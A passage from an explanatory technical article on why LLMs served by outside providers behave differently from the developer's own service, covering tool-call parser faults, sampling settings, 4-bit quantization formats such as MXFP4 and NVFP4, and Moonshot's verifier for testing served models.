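- The parser, which extracts tool calls from the model's output, discarded usable calls if their labels differed slightly from the expected pattern.

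After Moonshot corrected its prompt template, the model made 1,325 tool calls, of which 1,007 were valid. Some of the invalid calls were to tools that the user's request had not offered. Moonshot's own service prevents these by restricting which tokens the model can choose, so the service's perfect score doesn't come from the model alone.

Unexpected benchmark scores can also come from wrong sampling settings, which Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with Kimi K2.6, identifies as the cause of a significant share of the cases users reported. Moonshot's service now enforces the recommended settings when the model is reasoning. The company then found other widespread differences between its service and outside providers, but it doesn't say how many came from quantization.

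None of the three training objectives covers such faults, because they all deal with errors in the model's numbers. When a parser discards a correct tool call, the model has already produced its output, so no choice of weights would help. The same is true of the faulty token search in Anthropic's TPU software. A missing marker, however, changes the model's input, so a developer could in principle train on damaged prompts. But they would have to anticipate that particular fault, and repairing the software takes much less work.

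### Publishing formats and testing the served model

A developer can publish a tested copy of the model in each format they support instead of guessing which format providers will choose. This takes more work than releasing one version, but short distillation runs like those of Xin and colleagues keep the extra work small. For the few 4-bit formats in common use, separate copies seem better than a jointly trained model that is slightly worse in all of them. Joint training makes more sense when a provider wants to switch between bit widths while storing only one copy.

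Publishing a list of supported formats won't stop providers from converting a model to other formats if the supported ones run slowly on their chips. A threefold difference in cost, as with INT4 on the B300, gives them a strong reason to convert. The list has to include formats that suit the chips providers use, and the developer has to extend it when new chips appear.

A developer can also choose a training format that converts to others without loss. MXFP4 and NVFP4 both use FP4 elements, and an NVFP4 scale can represent 18 consecutive powers of two. A block of 32 MXFP4 weights can therefore become two NVFP4 blocks of 16 with the same elements and scale. The conversion is exact as long as the largest scale in a tensor is no more than about 131,000 times the smallest. A model trained with simulated MXFP4 weights could then run in NVFP4 with exactly the weights it had in training. Quantizing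 the activations or any other layers would still introduce new errors.

Testing the model as a provider serves it can detect errors even when nobody knows their source. Moonshot's verifier first checks that a service enforces the right settings, then runs five benchmarks chosen to expose particular faults. For example, long answers to AIME problems can reveal cache errors and quantization damage that short tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot also gives providers early access to new models so they can find problems before users do, and it plans to publish the providers' results.

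But a test only detects the kinds of failure it measures, and providers must repeat it whenever they change their software, chips or number format. Neither Moonshot's verifier nor NVIDIA's benchmarks for its converted models measure refusals, which can change while other scores stay about the same.
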